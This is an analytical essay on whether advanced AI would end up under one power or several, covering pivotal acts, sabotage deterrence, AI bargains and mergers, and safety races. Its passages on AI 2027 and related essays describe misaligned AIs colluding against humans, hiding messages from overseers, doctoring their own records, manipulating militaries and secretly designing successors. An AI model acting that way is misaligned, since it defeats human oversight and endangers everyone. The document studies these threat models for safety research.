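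Yudkowsky thought that only an AGI powerful enough to be dangerous could stop all the other projects. He reasoned that people cannot stop them unaided today, and that an AI too weak to be a threat would not help enough. He also expected alignment to be too hard to solve within two years, so the first developer would probably have no safe way to use its AGI for this. He argued that survival requires stopping the others, which gives a developer who accepts the argument a reason to try, but he did not predict that anyone would succeed.

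One participant in the discussion replied that nobody wants an AI that kills everyone, so the leaders could win over other developers by giving them the benefits of a safe one. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would go ahead anyway, because they expected the result to be exciting or profitable and did not believe it would destroy the world.

A reader of Yudkowsky's arguments objected that he treats having AGI as a yes-or-no matter. If capability comes by degrees, somewhat aligned AIs could make the next unaligned AI a little less likely, and that improvement could build on itself. The reader did not think this was the most likely outcome, but pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument rules it out. Yudkowsky himself had come to find it more plausible that the world would spend some time with AIs below superintelligence, because language models had gained general abilities simply by growing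 larger. He was not sure that such a period would help.

Events since then fit the gradual picture better. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before an open-weight model had similar hacking skills. This lowered the risk somewhat without Anthropic having to disable any rival. But five months is near the short end of Yudkowsky's window, and a head start on repairing software would do little against an AI that could kill everyone. How much small steps help depends on how dangerous the AI is when others obtain it.

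### Why the act might never come

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that developers solve technical alignment well enough for the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. He originally argued that the owners would probably still not carry out a pivotal act.

The first developer might not stop the others because its AGI might be too weak. If takeoff is fairly slow, the first AGIs will not be able to build anything like chip-melting machines. They would have to hack into existing projects and then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A stronger AGI might be able to stop rivals without these risks, but by then they may have AGI too. Suppose that the leader has a dangerous AGI in January, rivals have one by April, and the leader can stop them safely only from October. The leader must then either make a risky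 attempt before April or wait until October and act against rivals who also have AGI.

The people in charge might also lack the nerve to stop the others. Herd thinks they could find it if their AGI carefully explained what would happen once others had the technology. A commenter on the essay expected the AGI to advise the opposite, since an AI designed to warn its owner about disastrous orders might say that a winner-take-all contest would probably end in disaster and recommend cooperation.

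Herd thinks a government will most likely take control of the project. He thinks governments are more willing than companies to take the risks of trying to stop other developers, so government control would make both an attempt and nuclear escalation more likely.

Two days after publishing the essay, Herd revised his conclusion. The discussion had persuaded him that letting many owners have self-improving AGI was so obviously dangerous that the first group to build it would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hoped this group would declare a worldwide halt to AGI development, promise to share the benefits, and use its own AGI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. Another commenter had called the section arguing that no such act would occur "by far the weakest" in the essay.

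Herd changed his mind only about whether people would try to stop the others. He did not come to think that early AGIs would be stronger or that rival governments would react more calmly, so his revision raises the estimated chance of an attempt more than the estimated chance of success. A failed attempt would leave several AGI owners in place with good reason to fear each other.

Even if a developer succeeded in stopping its rivals, it would have to keep stopping them for a long time. In a debate about pivotal acts, one reader pointed out that after melting the world's GPUs, a developer would be the enemy of every government. It would have to defend itself against their armed forces and stop them from rebuilding their chip factories. To do that it would more or less have to become a world government, and an AI that could safely run one might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned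 superintelligence. Another reader suggested propaganda, or tiny machines that stayed in the environment and destroyed new GPUs, but did not present either as realistic. The first reader expected people to get around the machines by designing chips that the machines would not recognise.

### Critch's objection to planning one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with advocates of a pivotal act that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first developer must therefore shut them down by force. He expects that a company will probably have other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and the outsiders can help bring in regulation.

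Critch also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to sabotage its competitors must hire people who are comfortable with sabotage. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its own staff may come to distrust one another. Once it has a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves. Employees who leave will tell others about the plan. Competitors will fear for their property and even their safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

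Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance with non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI developers planning to do it themselves. He also reported with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to favour pivotal acts. This is some evidence that the leading companies would not attempt one, but it dates from 2022, and a company with such a plan would have good reason to hide it.

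Some readers found Critch's alternative less realistic than the plan he criticised. One pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite frightening results and many ideas for regulation. A year later the same reader conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research than this comparison suggested.

Critch replied that such criticisms look only at the act and ignore the fear that the intention causes beforehand. The reader accepted that the intention does harm, but thought that a single developer was still "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed than the world's major governments acting together. Neither side offered a calculation, and their disagreement is about how likely governments are to act in time. A third person proposed a compromise in which the developer tries to persuade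 governments first and keeps force as a backup. But the developer would then have to decide when persuasion had failed, and it might give up on persuasion very early if it feared that rivals were close.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published two months later, Critch argued that many institutions could together bring about the change that a pivotal act is meant to achieve. He imagined, for example, an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed this system on the world, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various states installed them. He expects the process to be safer because the changes would come piece by piece, and no laboratory would have to recruit people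 willing to attack everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening than melting GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. Others said that a rogue AI would be hard to recognise, so a system that fired too readily would destroy innocent people's computers, possibly in another country, while one that waited too long would miss a clever AI.

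Another critic distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented faulty tests from hurting people, but the lack of testing did much more damage. Similarly, a developer that waits for many institutions to agree will not itself cause a disaster, but a less careful developer may do so in the meantime. The critic preferred to look for gentler pivotal acts, such as having an AGI create fast-running emulations of human brains so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could work on the problem.

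Unlike a pivotal act, Critch's process might let the participating states and companies each keep their own AIs, so no developer would control the others. But if together they could reliably stop any project anywhere, their arrangement would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

### Why nuclear weapons limit what a leader can do

A developer that tries to shut down every rival will have to deal with the governments behind them, some of which have nuclear weapons. In November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed with Luisa Rodriguez whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. A state with a large lead in AI might remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, disabling the networks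 that carry orders to its forces, or building missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived an attack.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers have to listen for them, but the oceans are noisy and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint traces that people miss. The defender could respond with decoys, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

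AI is more likely to help find missile launchers that move by road. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and states often show their launchers in public parades, which provides pictures to train AI on. But states have cheap countermeasures here too, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster launchers.

A strike that destroys 95 per cent of a rival's weapons may therefore be a disaster for the attacker. If the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten missile submarines, its chance of sinking them all would be only 60 per cent, the same as for a leader facing ten rival AIs. A single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each submarine, at least one would survive about one time in ten. A new detection method might instead expose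 either the whole fleet or none of it. The attacker would then need to be sure that the method worked, but it could not test a first strike on the real target in advance.

The command networks may be easier to attack than the weapons. Some leaders have bunkers 700 metres underground, but the bunkers depend on digital connections to the forces outside, and hackers might reach those connections. An attack on the networks would also be hard to test, since the attacker cannot try it out without revealing it.

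A leader might also hold back for moral or political reasons. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. Technological superiority also does not guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Rapid progress in AI could weaken these protections. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether an attacker's AI improves faster than other states can adapt. Rivals would see a state covering the ocean floor with sensors in time to respond, but they might not notice if it only became much better at analysing data it already had. Even then, its armed forces would have to test the system, change their plans and rehearse thousands of steps, which usually takes much longer than the technical breakthrough.

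Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect every developer. An American company that disabled another American company's AI would not be attacking a nuclear power, and only its own government would be in a position to stop it. A quiet cyberattack on a foreign laboratory might also seem too minor to justify a nuclear threat. Winter-Levy notes that such threats are credible when a state's core interests are at stake, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. To make a credible threat over AI, a government would have to believe that losing its AI projects endangered such interests.

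### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments will expect the first developer to use its lead to stop the others. A rival that builds a superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Each state therefore has reason to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close, and if all the major powers can carry out that threat, none can safely try to build a superintelligence first. The proposal is called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a deliberate reference to the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

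A state might begin the sabotage with covert interference in a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the leading projects are vulnerable to all three. Their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. They also propose that states agree on warning signals and inspections, so that nobody attacks because of a misunderstanding.

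States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. It describes a standoff of this kind as a possible default, though the standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it. The precedents show that governments are willing to use sabotage, but they are weaker evidence that it works, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

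AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it can't detect the discovery of a better training method. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That may be true, but states still couldn't rely on sabotage to stop a project they hadn't noticed.

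The threat also needs a *red line*, a point at which sabotage becomes justified. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the moment when a large group of AIs begins to develop the next generation without human help. They argue that the line need not be precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But AIs are taking over research gradually, so a rival might not be able to tell when humans had stopped making any real decisions. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that the final stage could last only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, it lasts months to years.

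Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses it, so it has little reason to stop voluntarily. Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that stopping is worth 0, winning is worth W, and sabotage costs a state c more than stopping would. If sabotage works with probability s, and the state wins whenever it fails, then racing is worth (1 − s)W − sc. The state will stop only if

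s > W / (W + c)

If W is 100 and c is 25, an 80 per cent chance of successful sabotage is enough to deter it. But if c is close to zero, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, sabotage must be almost certain to succeed to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the policy can be useful even if a state races anyway, because the state must spend resources on protecting itself and reveals its intentions by doing so. Polarity also depends less on whether the threat deters a state than on whether the sabotage works. If rivals can repeatedly delay the leader until they catch up, nobody gains control, even if the threat deters no one. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have argued that it lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and a clear way to identify the attacker. Hendrycks and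 Khoja consider this irrelevant, since the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds, and sabotage can do that without anyone knowing who was responsible.

Better security may cause the most serious problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-driven surveillance and stronger defences may eventually make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States could then stop a rival only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But weak security lets thieves copy the leader's models. Tighter security would help the leader get far ahead by limiting both theft and sabotage, while leaving its rivals with only violent ways to stop it.

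Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early because it had poor intelligence about its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that danger, and add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Several AI powers would not necessarily survive such a war. But the same fears make it unlikely that a leader in AI could openly prepare to dominate the world without other states interfering.

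### What one developer would need

For the first developer to shut out all the others deliberately, several things would have to be true together:

- Its AI can disable every serious rival and keep new projects from starting, before any rival can defend itself.
- The developer knows that it is far enough ahead, and trusts its AI to carry out the plan.
- The people in charge decide to go through with it.
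- Their own government takes part, allows it, or finds out too late.
- Foreign states fail to sabotage the project beforehand, and the threat of nuclear retaliation does not stop it.

If each condition had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only 17 per cent. But they are not independent, because a much more capable AI would make most of them easier to meet. Suppose takeoff has an even chance of producing an overwhelming lead, and each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding with that lead and 45 per cent without it. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 40 per cent. A long list of obstacles is therefore weaker evidence against a single winner than it looks, if one large advantage could remove most of them.

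The conditions also depend on who is leading. A government would not need anyone's permission, but its rivals would watch it more closely and might treat an attempt to stop them as an act of war. An AI that had escaped human control and wanted power for itself would not need its developer to trust it or be willing to act. It would still have to overcome its rivals and any government that noticed in time.

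The first condition currently looks the hardest to meet. The leading closed developers are close together, and none has shown an AI that could disable the others and keep them from recovering. In a short, steep takeoff, the leader could build such an AI before the others caught up, but in a slower one they would probably catch up first.

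## When several AIs act as one: copies, bargains and coalitions

Even if no developer ever stops the others, the world may not end up with several independent AIs. Copies of one model might share the same goals, and AIs with different goals might merge or make a binding deal. Either could leave a single power in control without any AI ever having had a decisive strategic advantage. But alliances can also keep power divided if weaker AIs join forces against the strongest.

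### One model, many copies

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that can train one can also run thousands of copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access to that model than to train their own. A government that refuses to depend on a foreign AI may train its own, but because a failed attempt is so expensive, the government has good reason to copy a method that has already worked. If developers use their current AIs to build the next ones, each generation may inherit the goals of the last.

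A takeoff in which the AIs are much alike has been called a *homogeneous takeoff* since 2020, as opposed to a heterogeneous one, in which they differ widely. Similarity in alignment matters most. If all the AIs in use are about equally well aligned, there will probably be no loyal AI to oppose a disloyal one. This holds however many owners there are, since twenty companies could develop AI slowly, over decades, and still end up with AIs that have the same goals.

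*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, treats all the copies of an AI called Agent-4 as one character. OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story, runs 300,000 of them. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly during research and resistance would disrupt the group's work. The group does try to survive and expand, much as companies and government departments do, but it has far fewer internal factions.

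Copies may also need to communicate to act together. In one version of the story, OpenBrain becomes suspicious and locks the copies' shared memory, so they can only send each other messages in English, which weaker AIs read. When researchers isolate several copies and question them about their earlier work, they all give the same excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but contradict each other about the details. The scene is invented, but it is plausible that identical minds can find the same obvious plan without talking and would need to communicate to agree on an elaborate one. Humans may be able to block that communication.

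One reason to doubt that copies would stay united is that companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data for a particular job. If alignment depends on this later training, copies of one model could end up with different aims. The usual reply is that a sufficiently general AI can already do all the jobs, so fine-tuning only selects which one it does and leaves its aims unchanged. That seems more plausible for a little extra training than for a lot.

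Copies with identical goals can also conflict if each copy's goal refers to itself. If two copies each want their own employer to win a contract, only one can succeed. People have very similar brain structures, and they still fight. Updates might also divide copies. If a developer replaced an AI that wants to make blue paper clips with one that wants to make red ones, the old version would lose everything it cares about if the new one took over, however similar their code was.

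*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested how models treat themselves in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player is tempted to hold back. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions in five or six of nine combinations of instructions, by at most 4 points. With one exception, models told to serve the collective gave less when they thought they were facing themselves, and models told to be selfish gave more. In a further study with four copies of the same model in each game, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave more to its copies whatever its instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no significant difference. So recognising a copy does not reliably make a model cooperate.

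Models can also cooperate with opponents that have nothing in common with them. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other in a single round but both do better if both cooperate. Against 240 well-known strategies, the models did about as well as the best of them. They tended not to betray first, retaliated when betrayed, and were willing to forgive. When an opponent changed its strategy halfway through, they adjusted within a few rounds.

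*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models have become alike in how they compete, but how readily they cooperate depends on who made them and when. Some of its games used 13 fixed opponents, such as one that always copies the other player's last move, so that every model faced the same behaviour. The finding is some evidence against expecting companies that use similar methods to produce AIs with the same character. But all these experiments are games played for points, and a model with real power to gain might behave differently.

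Copies of an AI are most likely to act as one when they work for the same owner and share a memory. They are much less likely to do so if rival governments have retrained them and kept them apart, and counting them as a single actor in that case would be a mistake without further evidence.

### Why rivals might merge

AIs with different goals could still prefer a deal to a war. Suppose AI A has a 70 per cent chance of beating AI B in a war that would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If the total is 100, fighting is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to A and 0.3 × 80 = 24 to B. Any split that gives A between 56 and 76 is better for both than fighting. A split of 70 to 30, which matches their chances of winning, falls inside that range.

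More generally, if A would win with probability p and war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, A should accept any share above p(1 − d) and B any share above (1 − p)(1 − d). The range of deals that suit both has width d, so the more destructive the war would be, the more room there is to bargain. This assumes that each AI values resources in proportion to their amount. An AI that cared only about having everything would reject any split.

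A deal is worth little if the stronger side can break it later. Two AIs could solve this problem by merging. They would jointly build a successor that pursued a compromise between their goals, hand over everything they controlled to it, and shut down, so neither would be left to break the agreement.

The AIs would have to define the compromise carefully. Suppose A wants red paper clips, B wants blue ones, and both colours take the same amount of material to make. A successor that maximised 0.7 × red + 0.3 × blue would make only red clips, because each red clip adds more to the total. If it instead maximised red^0.7 × blue^0.3, it would use 70 per cent of its material for red clips and 30 per cent for blue.

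Each AI would also need to confirm that the successor had the agreed goal and that its partner had not secretly changed that goal. To do this, they would have to solve the alignment problem for their successor. AIs that could not solve it would have little reason to trust a merger, so mergers are plausible only if AIs become much better at alignment than people are now.

### A worked bargain

Both endings of *AI 2027* include such a deal. In the first, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite the warning signs, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, has different goals, but it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each gains control of factories and arms by persuading its own country's armed forces that the other country is building terrifying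 weapons. In 2029 they propose peace, and both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a successor the two AIs designed together. Consensus-1 is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it serves a compromise between its two designers and has no rival.

In the second ending, the Americans slow down and build an AI they can trust, Safer-4. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned, and approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources.

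The two AIs don't trust each other at all, so they rely on hardware. Consensus-1's main purpose is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. The new chips can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, starting with the most important, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Once Consensus-1 runs on a large majority of the chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home, so they don't have to find every old chip.

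A government might still cheat by hiding a few data centres, but a cluster with 5 per cent of the old computing power would do AI research at roughly 5 per cent of the old speed. That would matter little for a short time, but if the treaty simply kept all declared chips switched off, the government that hid more computing power would gain the advantage over the years. The governments in the story therefore also consider attaching devices to each chip that report what it is doing, with regular inspections to detect tampering.

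A party's share of the gains need not match its strength. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel in which several American companies are closely matched, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it. It then forms what the story calls a "corporate merger" with the leading Chinese AI, later named Deep-2. Hundreds of thousands of instances of both work together, and neither AI can seize power without the other.

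Deep-2 and Agent-4 then bargain with Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to humans. They would probably lose a war, and a few weeks earlier they had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Yet they get three quarters of space, because they are willing to gamble and Elara-3 wants to avoid deaths. As an invented example, suppose Elara-3 had a 90 per cent chance of winning, but the deaths would reduce the value of victory to it from 100 to 25. Fighting would then be worth 22.5, less than a quarter of space, which would be worth 25. Deep-2 takes twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

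Enforcement is much harder in the sequel. Making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the treaty depends on shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips, and watching for hidden laboratories. Auditors then get devices that show whether a server is training AI, so the governments can lift the limits on cables and gradually restart their data centres. The scenario's author thinks the deal could just as easily have collapsed into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo commented that the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic.

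The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The author could not say whether this reveals something about the world or only a lack of imagination. The idea of a merger came from the earlier story, so the two scenarios that end in one are not independent evidence for it. They show how a deal could work, but not how likely it is.

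Governments might make a deal before AIs can. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a later scenario from the AI 2027 team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. Many countries could have advanced AI in such a world. But if the two governments could enforce the ban on everyone, including each other, their agreement would have much in common with a singleton.

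### Whether AIs would side with each other

In these stories, the AIs settle the important terms among themselves. Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that we should expect this. The essay replies to people who hope to control several misaligned AIs by making them supervise and betray one another.

Very good reasoners may think alike. If so, each AI could predict the others' decisions by examining its own reasoning. An AI that decided to conspire could then expect the others to do so too, without sending any message. Humans would reason differently, so they could not coordinate with the AIs in this way. If the AIs could communicate, they could also hide messages in ordinary text or computer code, and agree to build a joint successor that would serve each of their goals. Humans could not safely join that deal, because they would have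 no way to check the successor's goals.

Ruthenis thinks a simpler mechanism would be enough: powerful parties communicate with each other faster and more easily than with weak ones. Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other by offering to lead one nation's rival into a trap. But the nations meet far more often with each other than with the tribe, so the plot comes out during their negotiations, and the rival makes a better offer than the tribe could.

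A critic replied that colonisers mostly competed with each other, and that tribes could affect their fate by choosing an ally. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off, and the critic did not claim that they usually had. Even if the critic is right about the colonisers, humans can take little comfort from this history, because rivalry between stronger parties did not usually save the independence of weaker ones.

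Alliances might also include humans on both sides. *AI 2027* notes that Hernán Cortés destroyed the Aztec capital with armies mostly of its local enemies, and officials in the story fear that an escaped AI would likewise ally with a foreign government. The critic of Ruthenis's essay expected AIs that were partly aligned with humans to form one coalition and misaligned AIs to form another. Ruthenis conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one the essay attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest in *The Polarity Problem* that humans could keep some influence inside a coalition of AIs, as small states do in alliances today. All these alliances require some AIs to be friendlier than others, which a homogeneous takeoff would make unlikely.

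Engineers may be able to make it harder for AIs to conspire by having them forget each request after answering it, as many software services do. An AI that assesses a hospital patient and then a building, with no memory of the patient and no idea who is asking, has little opportunity to plot. However, customers also want AIs that remember their work and collaborate on long projects, and developers would have to give up these valuable features to keep every AI this isolated.

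An AI might also expose a plot because doing so could win human trust and get rid of a competitor, but humans would have to believe it. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that the scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then China has a copy.

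### How weaker AIs could contain the strongest

Cooperation between AIs could also preserve a multipolar world. Suppose one AI starts slightly ahead and uses its extra resources to grow faster than the rest. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who does this against computer opponents usually becomes unbeatable. Human opponents anticipate this and ally against the leader, and long games between them often settle into two evenly matched alliances. Advanced AIs would presumably anticipate it too. A leader that could defeat any one of them might still lose to several at once, and even AIs hostile to each other and to humans would want to stop whichever one was about to win.

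The coalition has to act before the leader outgrows it. Suppose the leader has 40 units of power and three rivals have 20 each, or 60 in total. If the leader's power doubles every twelve months and the rivals' every twenty-four, the leader overtakes all three together after about fourteen months. If everyone grows twelve times as fast, the rivals have about five weeks. AIs might negotiate an alliance in seconds, but they would also have to notice the threat and get weapons or computing power into place.

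Secrecy makes it harder to form a coalition against a leader, because rivals may not know how far ahead the leader is. The leader could also buy off one member with a generous deal, or attack before the others were ready. Each member might hope that the rest would do the fighting. Poor communication would hinder them too. If humans isolated their AIs to prevent a conspiracy against humanity, those AIs would also find it harder to combine against a leader, and the humans would have to organise the coalition themselves.

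A coalition can reduce the number of competitors even when it succeeds. In the AI Futures Project scenario, two companies merge partly to catch up with OpenBrain, and the government later forces OpenBrain to sell them most of its computing power. By the end, the United States has one leading developer instead of three.

History offers some support for balancing. From about the seventeenth century, European states repeatedly formed coalitions that stopped any one of them from conquering the rest. But Napoleon defeated several coalitions before one beat him, and rivals of a fast-growing AI might not get a second attempt. In ancient China, alliances against the state of Qin fell apart, and it had conquered its six rivals by 221 BC. The European balance also did little to protect people outside Europe, whom the same states colonised.

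For much of history, the main limits on an empire's growth were probably internal, such as revolts, slow messages and officials who pursued their own interests. An AI made up of loyal copies would have few of these problems. Its copies might exchange terabytes of data a second, while people manage roughly a word. Rivals would therefore have to form coalitions to limit its growth. But they could negotiate far faster than kings and ambassadors did, so past failures to form coalitions may be a poor guide to whether AIs would succeed.

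### Which arrangements would last

Even a small yearly chance that a multipolar world will collapse into a single power adds up over time. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, collapse would be as likely as not within about 34 years, and there would be only a 13 per cent chance that several powers would remain after a century. A single power could also break up, though this would be less likely if it consisted of AIs that could reliably pass their goals on to their successors.

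Several AIs are most likely to remain separate if they are close in strength, grow at similar rates and can defend themselves with few resources. Slower growth near the limits of technology also helps, because it gives coalitions more time to form. A leader that grows much faster than its rivals can organise against it would probably end this balance. A new ability to make binding deals might also end it, even between perfectly matched AIs, because they could then merge.

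The AIs could also make a more limited deal, in which they divide up territory, keep their separate identities and create an enforcer with power only over breaches of the agreement. If the enforcer could overrule all of them, the world would have a singleton, but each AI would still get part of what it wanted. If it could only punish small violations, the balance between the AIs would still depend on their own strength.

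Expansion into space might make a division between AIs permanent. An AI established around a distant star would be very hard to dislodge, because it could prepare its defences during the long time an attack took to arrive. Several AIs that each settled their own region could therefore coexist for millions of years. But if one of them could stop the others from launching spacecraft, it would eventually control nearly all the resources within reach, even if it never defeated its rivals on Earth.

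## How several competing AIs could cause a catastrophe

A world where several owners have powerful AIs could go badly wrong even if none of them dominates the rest. Developers might neglect safety to keep up with each other, or automated companies might leave people with no influence. One owner might do enormous damage while the others behaved well, or the strongest powers might go to war.

### Races that cut safety

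*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

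A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

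s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's carelessness only matters if that team wins. With two teams, each expects to win half the time. With ten, each expects to win a tenth of the time, so it has less reason to be careful.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead by Δ, and the runner-up's enmity towards it is e. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer than that, the runner-up would try to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and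 the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for µ = 2. This value means that the largest possible difference in skill matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
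| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here because a leader that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by being careful. But when capability counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability weighted heavily (µ = 5), the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

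An enmity of 1 is hard to believe if the disaster would kill everyone, since most people would rather see a rival succeed than die themselves. But even at a moderate enmity of 0.1, five fully informed teams have a 12 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that don't believe in the danger would take even fewer precautions.

A better objection is that precautions may not slow a developer down much. Customers don't want an AI that ignores their instructions, so some safety work makes a product more competitive. Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* cites research which found that companies in some industries have competed to improve safety. Competition is less likely to encourage precautions that customers never notice, such as months of extra testing before release.

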